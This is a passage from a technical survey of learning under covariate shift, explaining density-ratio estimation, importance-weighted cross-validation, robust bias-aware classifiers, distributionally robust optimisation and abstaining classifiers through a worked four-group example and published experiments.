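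Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, designed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) partly to solve this tuning problem. It models the ratio as a function ŵ(x) = Σ α_l · φ_l(x), where the φ_l are non-negative basis functions and the coefficients α_l may not be negative. Multiplying the training density by ŵ(x) gives an estimate of the test density. The divergence between the true test density and this estimate is

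Σ Q(x) · log [Q(x)/P(x)] − Σ Q(x) · log ŵ(x).

The first sum does not depend on ŵ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. KLIEP maximises the average of log ŵ over the test inputs, subject to an average ŵ of 1 over the training inputs. Raising ŵ where test inputs are common improves the objective, but raising it at some training inputs means lowering it at others, so ŵ ends up high where test inputs are common and training inputs are rare. The problem is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution.

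The basis functions are Gaussian bumps centred on up to 100 of the test inputs, where the ratio is most likely to be large. KLIEP holds out some test inputs and picks the bump width that gives the highest average log ŵ on them. This needs no labels and leaves the training sample intact, which helps when labelled data are scarce. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues proved in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) that the estimate converges to the best one available, at a rate of 1/√n for a fixed set of basis functions. Their proof assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, so it does not cover a region like group D.

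#### How the estimators compare

In the paper that introduced KLIEP, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested the methods on normal distributions like those in the twenty-dimensional example, with 100 training and 1,000 test inputs. The error of separate density estimation increased sharply as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 20. The three direct methods tended to do better if their kernel width was suitable. KLIEP, tuned by cross-validation, was significantly more accurate than the classifier.

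They then used the estimated weights to train predictors on nine benchmark datasets with an artificial shift. With the error of unweighted training set to 1, the average test error was 0.94 with KLIEP, 1.06 with the classifier and 1.07 with separate densities. Kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 across the three widths they reported. Results varied a good deal between datasets and trials, and KLIEP's inventors ran the comparison. Bickel's results were more favourable to classifiers, so the ranking is not settled. Still, the errors above 1 show that training with poorly estimated weights can be worse than training without weights.

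All of these methods work poorly when P and Q are far apart. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses a test case in which two normal distributions with variance 1 have means of 0 and 4 in every dimension. About 2% of training inputs lie closer to the test mean than to the training mean in one dimension, but only about one in eight billion do in ten dimensions. A sample of realistic size then contains nothing between the two clusters, and many classifiers can separate them perfectly while implying very different ratios. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy by Rhodes and colleagues, who construct a chain of intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbouring datasets. This can improve the estimate of the ratio, but it adds no labelled examples in the region where the test inputs lie.

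### Choosing a model without test labels

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues argue that using a more flexible model does not remove the need for weights. A model can be too flexible, in which case its estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Practitioners usually choose a suitable level of complexity by cross-validation, which itself needs weights under covariate shift. The argument is strong because it applies even to people who intend to train without weights.

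Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled examples into k parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The held-out examples come from P, so the score estimates the training risk. In the running example, the ERM constant would score about 0.57 bits and the weighted constant about 1.10. Cross-validation would therefore choose the ERM constant, although it has the higher test loss on groups A to C. This bias is systematic because, among models of the same form, the unweighted fit is meant to minimise training risk, so a score that estimates training risk will tend to favour it.

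Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct the score by multiplying each held-out loss by w(x):

(1/k) Σ_j (1/|T_j|) Σ w(x) · ℓ(f_j(x), y), with the inner sum over the examples (x, y) in T_j.

Here T_j is the part left out and f_j is the predictor fitted on the rest. With exact weights, the two constants in the example score about 0.89 and 1.51 bits, which reverses the choice.

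The proof applies the reweighting identity once more. Each left-out example is independent of the predictor fitted on the others, so its weighted loss on average equals that predictor's test risk. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected test risk after training on n − 1 examples, which is nearly the same as for n. The proof assumes that the ratio is known and finite, but places no conditions on the loss, the model or the training method.

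Their experiments compare two ways of choosing an exponent λ. They raise each weight w(x) to the power λ, so that λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Values in between limit the variance that large weights cause. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curved function, using 150 training examples centred at 1 and test inputs centred at 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose λ and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. In a classification problem, the error rates were 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation.

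The results on real data were less dramatic. The same authors classified brain signals recorded from five people, with training and test data from different sessions. On 14 datasets, choosing λ by weighted cross-validation gave a lower error rate than no weighting in five cases and a higher one in one. It beat ordinary cross-validation in three cases and never did worse, but the largest difference was 1.3 percentage points. The test sets had 30 to 126 examples, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

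An unbiased score can also be too noisy to be useful. If a held-out set has 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that none comes from group C, and the weighted score then omits that group. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) cites a bound by Cortes and colleagues that links the score's variance to a measure of the distance between P and Q. Kimura and Hino also report experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true test error. This could happen because a typical sample contains too few high-weight examples, while a rare one contains too many.

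Importance weighting also faces a practical obstacle, since the weights require unlabelled test inputs during tuning. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tunes every method on training data alone, on the grounds that practitioners must do so before deployment. It acknowledges that this can favour settings that are overconfident on shifted data.

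Zhang and colleagues average linear models fitted with many values of the exponent λ between 0 and 1, rather than selecting one. They choose the mixture using an estimate of test error plus a penalty on variance. If the model is misspecified, the excess test error approaches that of the best possible mixture. If the model is well-specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, the mixture concentrates near λ = 0, which is ordinary least squares. The user does not need to know in advance which case applies. The guarantee requires a bounded ratio and sufficiently accurate estimates of it.

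### The group without weights

Group D makes up 10% of test inputs but has no training examples to reweight, so the weighted objective covers only the test risk from groups A to C.

With the exact ratio, the average weight over training inputs is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.90, and the shortfall from 1 is D's share of test inputs. This shortfall would be a useful warning, but it disappears when an estimator forces the average weight to 1. If KLIEP had one basis function per group, it would give A, B and C weights of 0.12, 4.9 and 44, all too high by the same factor of 1/0.90, which does not affect the fitted predictor. The estimated ratio at D, however, would grow without limit, because raising it improves the objective and the constraint does not restrict it when D has no training inputs. Kernel mean matching with the same features and an average weight of exactly 1 would divide D's missing share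 equally among the other three groups, and the weighted constant would then be 0.47 instead of 0.46.

The weighted constant still predicts 0.46 for D. Because this is close to one half, its expected loss there is between 0.88 and 1.13 bits whatever the true labels are, compared with 0.21 to 2.90 bits for the ERM constant. But the weighted constant is close to one half only because the label frequencies in the other groups happen to put it there. Reweighting does not move the two-parameter logistic regression's predictions for D closer to one half, because that model is well-specified on A to C and converges to the same parameters with or without weights.

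## The case for predicting against the worst case

The weighted constant gave group D a probability near one half only by luck. Worst-case prediction is designed to produce this kind of caution. Where the training data don't determine the labels, it minimises the loss under the least favourable labels consistent with those data. Liu and Ziebart (2014) built the robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier on this idea in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*.

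### A game over the unknown labels

The classifier comes from a game between two players. The predictor chooses a label distribution p̂(y | x) for every input. An adversary then chooses the label distribution a(y | x) that test inputs will follow. The predictor tries to minimise the test log loss and the adversary tries to maximise it:

Σ Q(x) · Σ a(y | x) · [−log p̂(y | x)], with the inner sum over the labels y.

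The test distribution Q is fixed and both players know it. The adversary controls only the labels, and must respect certain statistics of the training data. Let f(x, y) be a list of features of an input and its label, and let c be the average of f over the training distribution. Any label distribution that the adversary chooses must give the same average:

Σ P(x) · Σ a(y | x) · f(x, y) = c.

Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. In the running example, c is then the overall frequency of positive labels in training, 0.866. The adversary can make every input in C positive or every one negative, as long as it makes small changes in A and B to keep the overall frequency at 0.866. It can choose any labels in D, because D contributes nothing to the training average.

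Under covariate shift, the true label distribution also satisfies the constraint, so the adversary could choose it. The predictor's actual test loss therefore cannot exceed its worst-case loss, as long as c and Q are accurate.

### Why the solution has the highest entropy

The loss is convex in p̂ and linear in a, so by a standard minimax theorem the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. If the adversary moves first, the predictor's best reply is to copy the adversary's distribution, because log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The loss is then the entropy of the labels given the input, averaged over Q:

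H(a) = −Σ Q(x) · Σ a(y | x) · log a(y | x).

With two labels, the entropy at an input is 0 bits if the label is certain and 1 bit if both labels are equally likely. Among the label distributions that match the training statistics c, the adversary picks the one with the highest average entropy on the test inputs. The predictor's optimal choice is the same distribution.

To find it, we add a multiplier θ for each statistic and a multiplier λ(x) that makes the probabilities at x sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a(y | x) to zero gives

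−Q(x) · [log a(y | x) + 1] + P(x) · θ·f(x, y) + λ(x) = 0.

Dividing by Q(x) and solving for the probability gives the RBA classifier:

p̂(y | x) = exp[ (P(x)/Q(x)) · θ·f(x, y) ] / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without the ratio, this would be ordinary logistic regression. The ratio appears because the entropy is an average over Q while the constraint is an average over P. A confident prediction at x gives up entropy in proportion to Q(x) and helps to match the statistics in proportion to P(x), so the solution places its confidence where P(x)/Q(x) is high.

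Where P(x) is zero, the exponent is zero and all labels get equal probability. Unlike reweighting, the method therefore does not need P to be positive wherever Q is. As Q(x) shrinks towards zero, the exponent grows without limit and the prediction becomes nearly certain. With θ = 0.25 and the single feature above, an input forty times as common in training as at test time gets a probability of 0.99995 of being positive. A negative label there would give a log loss of about 14 bits. Such inputs contribute little to the test loss if Q is right, but they could add much more if the test population drifts back towards P.

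### Fitting the classifier from training averages

The multipliers θ that solve the game also maximise the expected log-likelihood of the test labels. That objective looks unusable, since no test labels are available. But the derivative of log p̂(y | x) contains the factor P(x)/Q(x), and multiplying it by Q(x) leaves P(x). The gradient is

c − Σ P(x) · Σ p̂(y | x) · f(x, y),

which is the average of the features in the training data minus their average under the model's own predictions at the training inputs. Both are ordinary training averages.

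Liu and Ziebart's algorithm starts with θ = 0, which makes every prediction uniform. At each step, it computes the predictions at the training inputs, using the ratio P(x)/Q(x), and moves θ along the gradient. In the running example, the first predictions are all 0.5 and the observed frequency is 0.866, so θ rises to about 0.25, where the two match. The problem is convex, so the algorithm converges to a global optimum. In practice c comes from a sample, so Liu and Ziebart allow the match to be off by a small margin, which is equivalent to penalising large values of θ. They use standard bounds on sampling error to choose the penalty.

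RBA counts every training example once, however common its type is at test time, so its fit depends less on the few examples from group C than a reweighted fit does. It still needs the density ratio, which can be estimated by methods such as those in the previous section, but errors in the ratio matter less where P(x) is small. Overestimating P/Q tenfold in group C would move the prediction there only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

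### The four groups under one constraint

With the single feature, the prediction for a positive label is 1/(1 + exp[−θ · P(x)/Q(x)]), and matching 0.866 requires θ ≈ 0.251.

| Group | P/Q | True probability | RBA prediction | Expected loss, RBA (bits) | Expected loss, ERM constant 0.866 (bits) | Expected loss, weighted constant 0.46 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
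| B | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.502 | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
| D | 0 | unknown | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.90 | 0.88 to 1.13 |
| A to C, weighted by Q | | | | 0.84 | 1.51 | 0.89 |

RBA predicts well in group A, and its predictions elsewhere are close to uniform. Its loss across groups A to C is 0.84 bits, lower than that of either constant prediction. Group D adds exactly 0.10 bits whatever its labels are, bringing the total to 0.94 bits.

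We could have calculated that total without knowing the true probabilities for any group. The loss at an input is log Z(x) minus (P(x)/Q(x)) · θ·f(x, y). The second term averages to θ·c over Q, and the training statistics fix that value. Every label distribution that matches c exactly therefore gives RBA the same test loss, which the user can calculate before seeing any test labels.

The same property is a disadvantage when the actual labels are more favourable than the worst case. Suppose that the true probability is 0.9 in every group. The ERM constant is then also 0.9, which is correct. The only change in RBA's input is that the training frequency rises from 0.866 to 0.9, so θ rises to about 0.311.

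| Group | RBA prediction | Expected loss, RBA (bits) | Expected loss, ERM constant 0.9 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.943 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.517 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.502 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| A to C, weighted by Q | | 0.83 | 0.42 |

RBA's loss from A to C is now 0.83 bits, and ERM's is 0.42. RBA loses the extra 0.41 bits because it predicts cautiously, allowing for other labels in B and C, which the single statistic does not exclude. Reweighting would also find the constant 0.9 here, so it would have no extra loss over ERM.

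Caution also does not reduce the number of mistakes. In the original example, RBA gives every group from A to C a probability above one half, so someone who had to choose labels would label them all positive, as they would with the ERM constant. With either method, the mislabelled inputs from these groups would make up 49% of the test population. With the weighted constant, the labels would be negative and the figure would be 41%, although its log loss is higher than RBA's. RBA's advantage is in its probabilities, so it mainly helps someone who can act on them, for instance by collecting more data before deciding.

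### Features as constraints on the adversary

In logistic regression, the features determine how the model generalises from one region to another. In RBA they restrict the adversary, and this changes which features are useful.

The earlier two-parameter logistic regression places the groups at positions 0 to 3 and fits A to C exactly when trained by ERM. RBA with the same two features has to match the overall frequency of positive labels and the average of position times label. Its predictions for A to D are about 0.903, 0.532, 0.506 and 0.5, and its loss is still 0.84 bits, because B and C together supply only a tenth of the training data and so the second statistic barely restricts the adversary. Which method has the lower total test loss depends on D. If the logistic pattern continues there, the total is about 0.75 bits for ERM and 0.94 for RBA. If the true probability in D is 0.9, the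 totals are 1.14 and 0.94.

Liu and Ziebart defend this reluctance to extrapolate by arguing that labels at the sparse edges of the training data could take either value and barely change the training statistics. The example supports this argument, since switching every label in C from negative to positive would change the overall frequency by 0.01, about one standard error in a sample of 1,000.

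Giving each group its own feature removes the excess caution in A, B and C. The feature for C, for example, equals 1 for positive inputs in C and 0 otherwise. Its training average is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the adversary can match this only by setting the probability in C to exactly 0.2. The predictions become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.72 bits, the minimum for these groups. If every true probability is 0.9 instead, the same features reduce RBA's loss to 0.42, the same as ERM's. The feature for D has a training average of zero regardless of the labels, so the prediction there stays at 0.5.

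This assumes exact statistics, but a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten examples from C. If the adversary can deviate from each observed frequency by two standard errors, and the observed frequencies equal the true ones, the predictions are about 0.88, 0.5 and 0.45. The loss rises to 0.82 bits, which undoes most of the improvement over using a single feature. Much of the caution in C is therefore due to a shortage of data, and extra features cannot remove it.

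### Importance weighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart also let an expert supply constraints based on outside knowledge. One possible belief is that the reweighted training statistics hold on the test distribution:

Σ Q(x) · Σ a(y | x) · f(x, y) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · Σ p*(y | x) · f(x, y).

The entropy and the constraint are now both averages over Q, so the ratio in the exponent becomes 1 and the classifier has the form of ordinary logistic regression. Its fitted parameters minimise the reweighted log loss. This result is their Theorem 3, and it makes importance weighting a special case of the game.

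For groups A to C, the constraint requires positive inputs to make up 0.41 of a total test share of 0.90. Entropy is highest when the probability is the same everywhere, so the prediction is 0.41/0.90, which is the weighted constant of 0.46. If we left D in the sum, the right-hand side would include no positive inputs from D, and the prediction would fall to 0.41, as though every input in D were negative.

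Liu and Ziebart call this a very strong assumption. That seems right for a small sample, where a few heavily weighted examples determine the reweighted average. But where P and Q overlap, the equation holds exactly for the full distributions, so with plenty of data it is correct information that plain RBA does not use. A user can impose both constraints. In the example, matching both the training frequency of 0.866 and the reweighted frequency gives predictions of about 0.917, 0.405 and 0.390 in A, B and C. The loss is 0.82 bits, lower than with either constraint alone.

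Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, let the user pick a "generalisation distribution" between P and Q, and assume that the training statistics still hold when reweighted to it. Choosing P gives plain RBA, and choosing Q gives importance weighting. In a synthetic example with 100 points and 5% of labels flipped, the test loss improved as the distribution widened from P, then worsened when it reached Q. The best width depends on how far the relation between features and labels generalises, which cannot be determined from the training data.

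### The original experiment

Liu and Ziebart's 2014 experiment used four datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. The tasks were to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, acceptable cars from unacceptable ones, winning tic-tac-toe positions from others, and nursery-school applications that were "not recommended" from the rest. For each dataset, they drew 50 biased training samples and 50 unbiased test samples. They created the bias by giving inputs random sampling probabilities that did not depend on the label. They then compared RBA with plain and reweighted logistic regression. All three methods used the inputs and their squares as features, without interactions.

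A uniform prediction costs 1 bit, which makes a natural baseline. RBA was significantly better than this baseline on all four datasets. Plain and reweighted logistic regression were significantly worse than it on three, but they beat RBA on the nursery data. The paper shows the averages only in a chart. NIPS's reviews of *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, which the conference published with Liu and Ziebart's reply, contain figures from a version of the experiment with unbiased test samples:

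| Dataset | RBA (bits) | Plain logistic regression (bits) | Reweighted (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Car | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 3.90 | 2.98 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

One reviewer objected that RBA was usually only slightly better than a uniform prediction, and wondered whether the artificial shifts had made the tasks too hard. Liu and Ziebart replied that a uniform prediction, which amounts to "I don't know", was itself difficult to beat on these tasks, and that a real system needs predictors that give this answer when appropriate. Both points are fair. RBA learnt almost nothing that helped predict labels on the mushroom and tic-tac-toe data, where its advantage came from avoiding confident mistakes, but it did learn something useful on the car data.

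The nursery result resembles the example with 0.9 in every group. The relation that logistic regression learnt from the biased sample also held for the test inputs, and RBA did worse because it does not assume that the relation carries over.

The two rival methods needed heavy regularisation (a strong penalty on large parameters). Without it their log loss was often extremely high, whereas RBA needed only a mild penalty based on sampling error. Liu and Ziebart say that they used the best penalty they tried for the rival methods, which favours those methods because a practitioner without test labels could not have identified it. But a strong enough penalty would drive every parameter to zero and bring any method's loss to 1 bit, so a loss of 3.90 also depends on the range of penalties tried. The experiment shows convincingly that RBA is safer without careful tuning, but the size of its lead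 is less informative.

### Kernels, other losses and regression

Adding features restricts the adversary further, which is a reason to use very many of them. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) does this with kernel functions. In one synthetic example, moving from first-order features to features up to the third order reduced the test loss from 0.74 to 0.53 bits, even though the true boundary was a straight line. The additional features helped by constraining the labels where P and Q overlap.

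Liu and colleagues also prove that kernel RBA converges to the lowest possible test loss and error rate as the sample grows. The proof requires a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, a penalty that shrinks at a suitable rate, an accurate density ratio, and positive probability under both P and Q at every input. When the distributions overlap in this way, the extra loss from caution therefore vanishes as the sample grows, but the theorem does not cover a region like group D.

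The experiments used 200 training and 200 test examples on most datasets. On a vehicle dataset with four classes, the average log loss was 1.92 bits for kernel RBA, 16.41 for kernel logistic regression and 87.69 for its reweighted version. A uniform prediction over four classes has a loss of 2 bits, so RBA again mainly avoided very large losses. Kernel RBA classified 38% of the vehicles correctly, against 37% for kernel logistic regression. In a task with a natural shift, where the classifier was trained on infant abalone and tested on adults, kernel RBA's loss was 1.58 bits, the same to two decimal places as a uniform guess among three classes. When the shift came from adding noise to images of handwritten digits, which left more overlap, kernel RBA's losses on two binary tasks were 0.39 and 0.42 bits, slightly better than those of the other kernel methods.

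Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper replaces log loss in the game with the error rate, for users who care more about mistakes than probabilities. The resulting classifier had the highest average accuracy on all four UCI datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant on one. On a spinal dataset, its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 80.5% for the same adversarial method without shift correction and 74.8% for a support vector machine, with or without weights. Liu and Ziebart also prove that the fitted classifier's worst-case test loss approaches the best achievable one at a rate of 1/m for m training examples, if the densities are accurate and the objective is sufficiently curved.

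The same paper addresses a weakness of RBA in high dimensions. If an input has 20 independent features, each with a P/Q ratio of 0.8, the joint ratio is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, and the prediction is almost uniform even though no single feature is unusual. To counter this, Liu and Ziebart divide the features into "views" and assume that the statistics for some views carry over to the test distribution. Each of those views then enters the exponent with its own, less extreme ratio.

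They tested this on documents in six categories, each available in several languages. In one task, classifiers trained on the English and French versions had to predict from the German and French ones. RBA with views had a loss of 1.88 bits, compared with 2.44 for plain RBA, 10.39 for reweighted logistic regression and 11.04 for unweighted logistic regression. A uniform guess has a loss of 2.58. On a dataset of spam and legitimate messages, RBA with views had a loss of 0.85 bits and reweighted logistic regression 0.97, but plain RBA had a loss of 1.80, worse than the 1 bit of a uniform guess. RBA's guarantee assumes an accurate density ratio and statistics that match the true labels, so at least one of these assumptions probably failed.

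*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016) extends the approach to numerical labels. A uniform distribution cannot represent ignorance in regression, because none exists over all real numbers. A broad reference distribution is a natural substitute, and the prediction returns to it where P(x)/Q(x) is small.

### Weighting both training and test inputs

Reweighting multiplies training losses by Q/P, which is unstable where P is small. RBA multiplies the features at prediction time by P/Q, and can put nearly all its confidence in the few test inputs where that ratio is large. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use both kinds of weight and limit each. For a constant C that the user chooses (unrelated to group C), they set

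- training weight: β(x) = min(Q(x)/P(x), C)
- test weight: α(x) = min(C · P(x)/Q(x), 1)

The functions α and β satisfy α(x) · Q(x) = β(x) · P(x) at every input, including inputs that only one of the distributions can produce. The average of β(x) · f(x, y) over training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of α(x) · f(x, y) over test data. The adversary must match this estimate, and the solution for log loss has the form exp[α(x) · μ·f(x, y)]/Z(x), with multipliers μ. If C is at least the maximum of Q/P, α equals 1 everywhere and the method reduces to reweighting. Setting β to 1 and α to P/Q gives RBA.

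With C = 1 in the running example, the test weights are 1 for A, 0.225 for B, 0.025 for C and 0 for D. The weight of A falls from 9 under RBA to 1, while B and C keep theirs. Group A therefore accounts for less of the statistic, and the predictions for A to D become 0.87, 0.60, 0.51 and 0.5. The prediction for B improves from 0.51 to its true value of 0.60, but the prediction for group C moves slightly further from 0.2, and the loss from A to C stays at 0.84 bits.

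Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove that capping the training weights at C = B/√D reduces the sampling error as much as having D times as many examples would. Here B is the highest value of Q/P, and D is at least 1 and does not refer to the groups. The drawback is that the classifier makes confident predictions only where α(x) is well above zero. For real data, they adapt kernel mean matching to find both sets of weights from unlabelled inputs, and choose the D that gives the lowest worst-case loss, which requires no test labels.

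In their experiments, one version of double-weighting had the lowest or joint lowest average error in 17 of 21 scenarios. The gains were largest on newsgroup posts, where training and test data date from different periods. When classifying posts as computing or "talk", double-weighting had an error rate of 11%, compared with 34% for ordinary kernel mean matching, 37% for reweighting and 40% for RBA. On most other datasets the gap to the best rival was a few percentage points or less. The methods also differed in how they estimated and tuned their weights, so the newsgroup result is hard to attribute to double-weighting alone. RBA's poor results are consistent with the running example, in which better probabilities did not lead to fewer mistakes.

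### Adversaries that choose the test distribution

RBA takes Q as known and treats the labels as uncertain. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in the form used for covariate shift, instead keeps the relation between input and label as it is in the training data and lets the adversary choose the test distribution from a set of possibilities. DRO suits a user who must build a predictor before seeing any test inputs.

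*Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) considers medical researchers who develop a prognostic model without knowing which clinics will use it. An adversary reweights the training examples, for instance by sex or age group. The weights must average 1, and there is a limit on how extreme they can be. The learner minimises the highest weighted loss the adversary can produce. If unlabelled test inputs are available, the reweighted training inputs must also match some of their averages.

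The game can also be used to check the model. If one predictor is best under every reweighting the adversary can choose, then, under mild conditions, the ERM solution is too. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the worst-case losses of the ERM and robust solutions. A clear difference means that no single predictor is best under every reweighting and that correcting for a shift could help. With linear models, they found a significant difference on two of the ten datasets they tested, one on liver disease and one on car fuel consumption. A more flexible model removed the difference on both, which supports the argument for improving the model first.

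*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) presents a method that protects against high loss on subpopulations that nobody has identified in advance. The learner minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of inputs, those with the highest expected loss. In the running example, with a constant model and a fraction of one tenth, this worst-off tenth of the training distribution consists of B and C when the prediction is high. In B and C together, 56% of labels are positive, so the robust constant is 0.56. Its test loss from A to C is 0.92 bits, much better than ERM's 1.51, although the method never used Q. But with a fraction of one tenth, the adversary can raise a group's share at most tenfold, and C is forty times as common at test time as in training. If we reduce the fraction to one fortieth, the adversary can push the frequency of positive labels to either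 side of one half, and the best constant is 0.5.

Here the adversary ranks inputs by expected loss, but in a more common form of DRO it ranks individual examples by actual loss, so it can pick examples whose labels happen to give a high loss. In the running example, 13.4% of training labels are negative, so the worst tenth could be entirely negative, and the robust constant would be 0.5 even for a fraction of one tenth. The paper therefore calls the more common form conservative.

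Training against an adversary that only reweights training inputs gives no protection in group D, because reweighting cannot create examples there. A flexible model trained by DRO can make confident errors in D just as one trained by ERM can. Some theory excludes such regions by assumption. For covariate shift, *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) assumes that the density ratio lies between two positive constants. RBA does protect against errors in D, because its adversary can choose the labels there, but its user must know enough about Q to recognise that an input comes from D.

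## The case for abstaining on unsupported inputs

RBA gives both labels equal probability for inputs from group D, but someone still has to act on each of those inputs. A selective classifier can decline to label an input and leave it to a person, a further test or a slower system. The main argument for abstention is that it allows a guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, which is impossible for a classifier that must always answer.

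### Chow's rule

The study of selective classifiers began with Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the most probable label at x has probability p, predicting that label has an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to abstain when 1 − p exceeds c.

With two labels, the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of a positive label is above 1 − c, answers "negative" if it is below c, and otherwise abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule does not require the exact probability. If c is 0.2, for instance, any probability above 0.8 gives the answer "positive". The cost c can also depend on the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a hospital could set a higher cost of abstaining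 for urgent scans.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities it uses are known exactly, which never happens in practice. Covariate shift makes this problem worse, because a model's probabilities may be accurate on P and badly wrong on Q. The table below applies the rule to the running example with c = 0.25, using probabilities from four sources. Each cost is an average over the whole test population.

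| Source of probabilities | A | B | C | Cost from A to C | D | Cost from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | positive | abstain | negative | 0.19 | unknown | unknown |
| ERM constant 0.866 | positive | positive | positive | 0.49 | positive | 0 to 0.10 |
| Weighted constant 0.46 | abstain | abstain | abstain | 0.225 | abstain | 0.025 |
| RBA, single feature | positive | abstain | abstain | 0.21 | abstain | 0.025 |

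The ERM constant implies an error probability of 0.134 for every input, so the classifier never abstains, even though it is wrong on 80% of inputs in C. RBA made as many mistakes as the ERM constant when it had to answer. When it can abstain, its cautious predictions become useful and its loss falls nearly to the minimum, though it still needs the density ratio.

The same problem arises with log loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the optimal decision then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. In group C, this divergence accounts for most of the ERM constant's expected loss of 2.36 bits. The expected loss calculated from the model's own probabilities is only 0.57 bits. If abstaining incurs a loss of 1 bit, the model should abstain in C, but a decision based on its own probabilities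 would be to answer.

### Abstaining and forecasting fifty-fifty

An abstention and a forecast of one half both express doubt, and in one special case they incur the same expected loss. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) describes a game in which an adversary chooses the labels, subject to known limits on the error rates of a set of classifiers. If the penalty for abstaining is 1/2, abstaining is equivalent to guessing the label at random. If the penalty is lower, abstaining incurs less expected loss than a random guess, and if it is zero, the best policy is to abstain on every input.

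In that game, a classifier that must answer hedges by randomising its label on inputs where the weighted vote of the classifiers is weak. If the penalty for abstaining is less than 1/2, the optimal classifier instead abstains with some probability on those inputs and does not randomise when it answers. The result does not cover covariate shift, because Balsubramani assumes that labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution.

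A forecast of one half also does not explain why the label is uncertain. The label might be random at that input, like a coin toss, and then more training data would not help. Or the labels might follow a clear rule that the training data do not reveal, which may be true of group D. Chow's rule treats the two cases alike. PQ learning, in its basic form, concerns only the second, because it assumes every input has one correct label.

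### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues defined PQ learning as follows. A known class C of classifiers contains the true labelling rule f. The learner receives n inputs from P with their labels and n inputs from Q without labels. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and it rejects every input outside S. Two quantities measure its performance:

- err_Q, the probability that an input from Q is in S and h labels it wrongly
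- rej_P, the probability that an input from P is outside S.

For every P, every Q and every f in C, the learner must achieve rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a sample size and running time at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The error err_Q is the share of all test inputs that the classifier answers incorrectly. If it rejects 90% of test inputs and mislabels half of the rest, err_Q is only 5%, even though half of its answers are wrong. Users who rely on those answers need the error rate among answered inputs, which is err_Q divided by the coverage on Q.

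Either requirement is trivial by itself, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) observe in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. A learner can avoid all errors by rejecting everything, or avoid all rejections by answering everything. Without a limit on rejections, a learner that always abstains would satisfy the definition, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. The limit applies to P, even though the user will apply the classifier to Q, because no limit on Q could hold in general. If P and Q have disjoint supports, a learner with no other knowledge may need to reject every test input. A limit on P ensures that the classifier still answers inputs of the familiar kind, and it is also a limit on Q if Q equals P. When the two differ, the rejection rate on Q can rise with the distance between them.

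#### Intervals on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple class to show why the learner needs both abstention and unlabelled test inputs. Inputs are points on a line, and the true rule labels a point positive if it lies in an unknown interval.

If the training data include positive examples, everything between the outermost ones must be positive, and everything beyond the nearest negative example on either side must be negative. Only the labels in the two gaps, one at each end of the interval, remain uncertain. By abstaining on inputs in these gaps, the learner makes no errors, whatever Q is. A classifier that can't abstain has to pick an endpoint in each gap, and Q could put all its weight on inputs that this choice mislabels.

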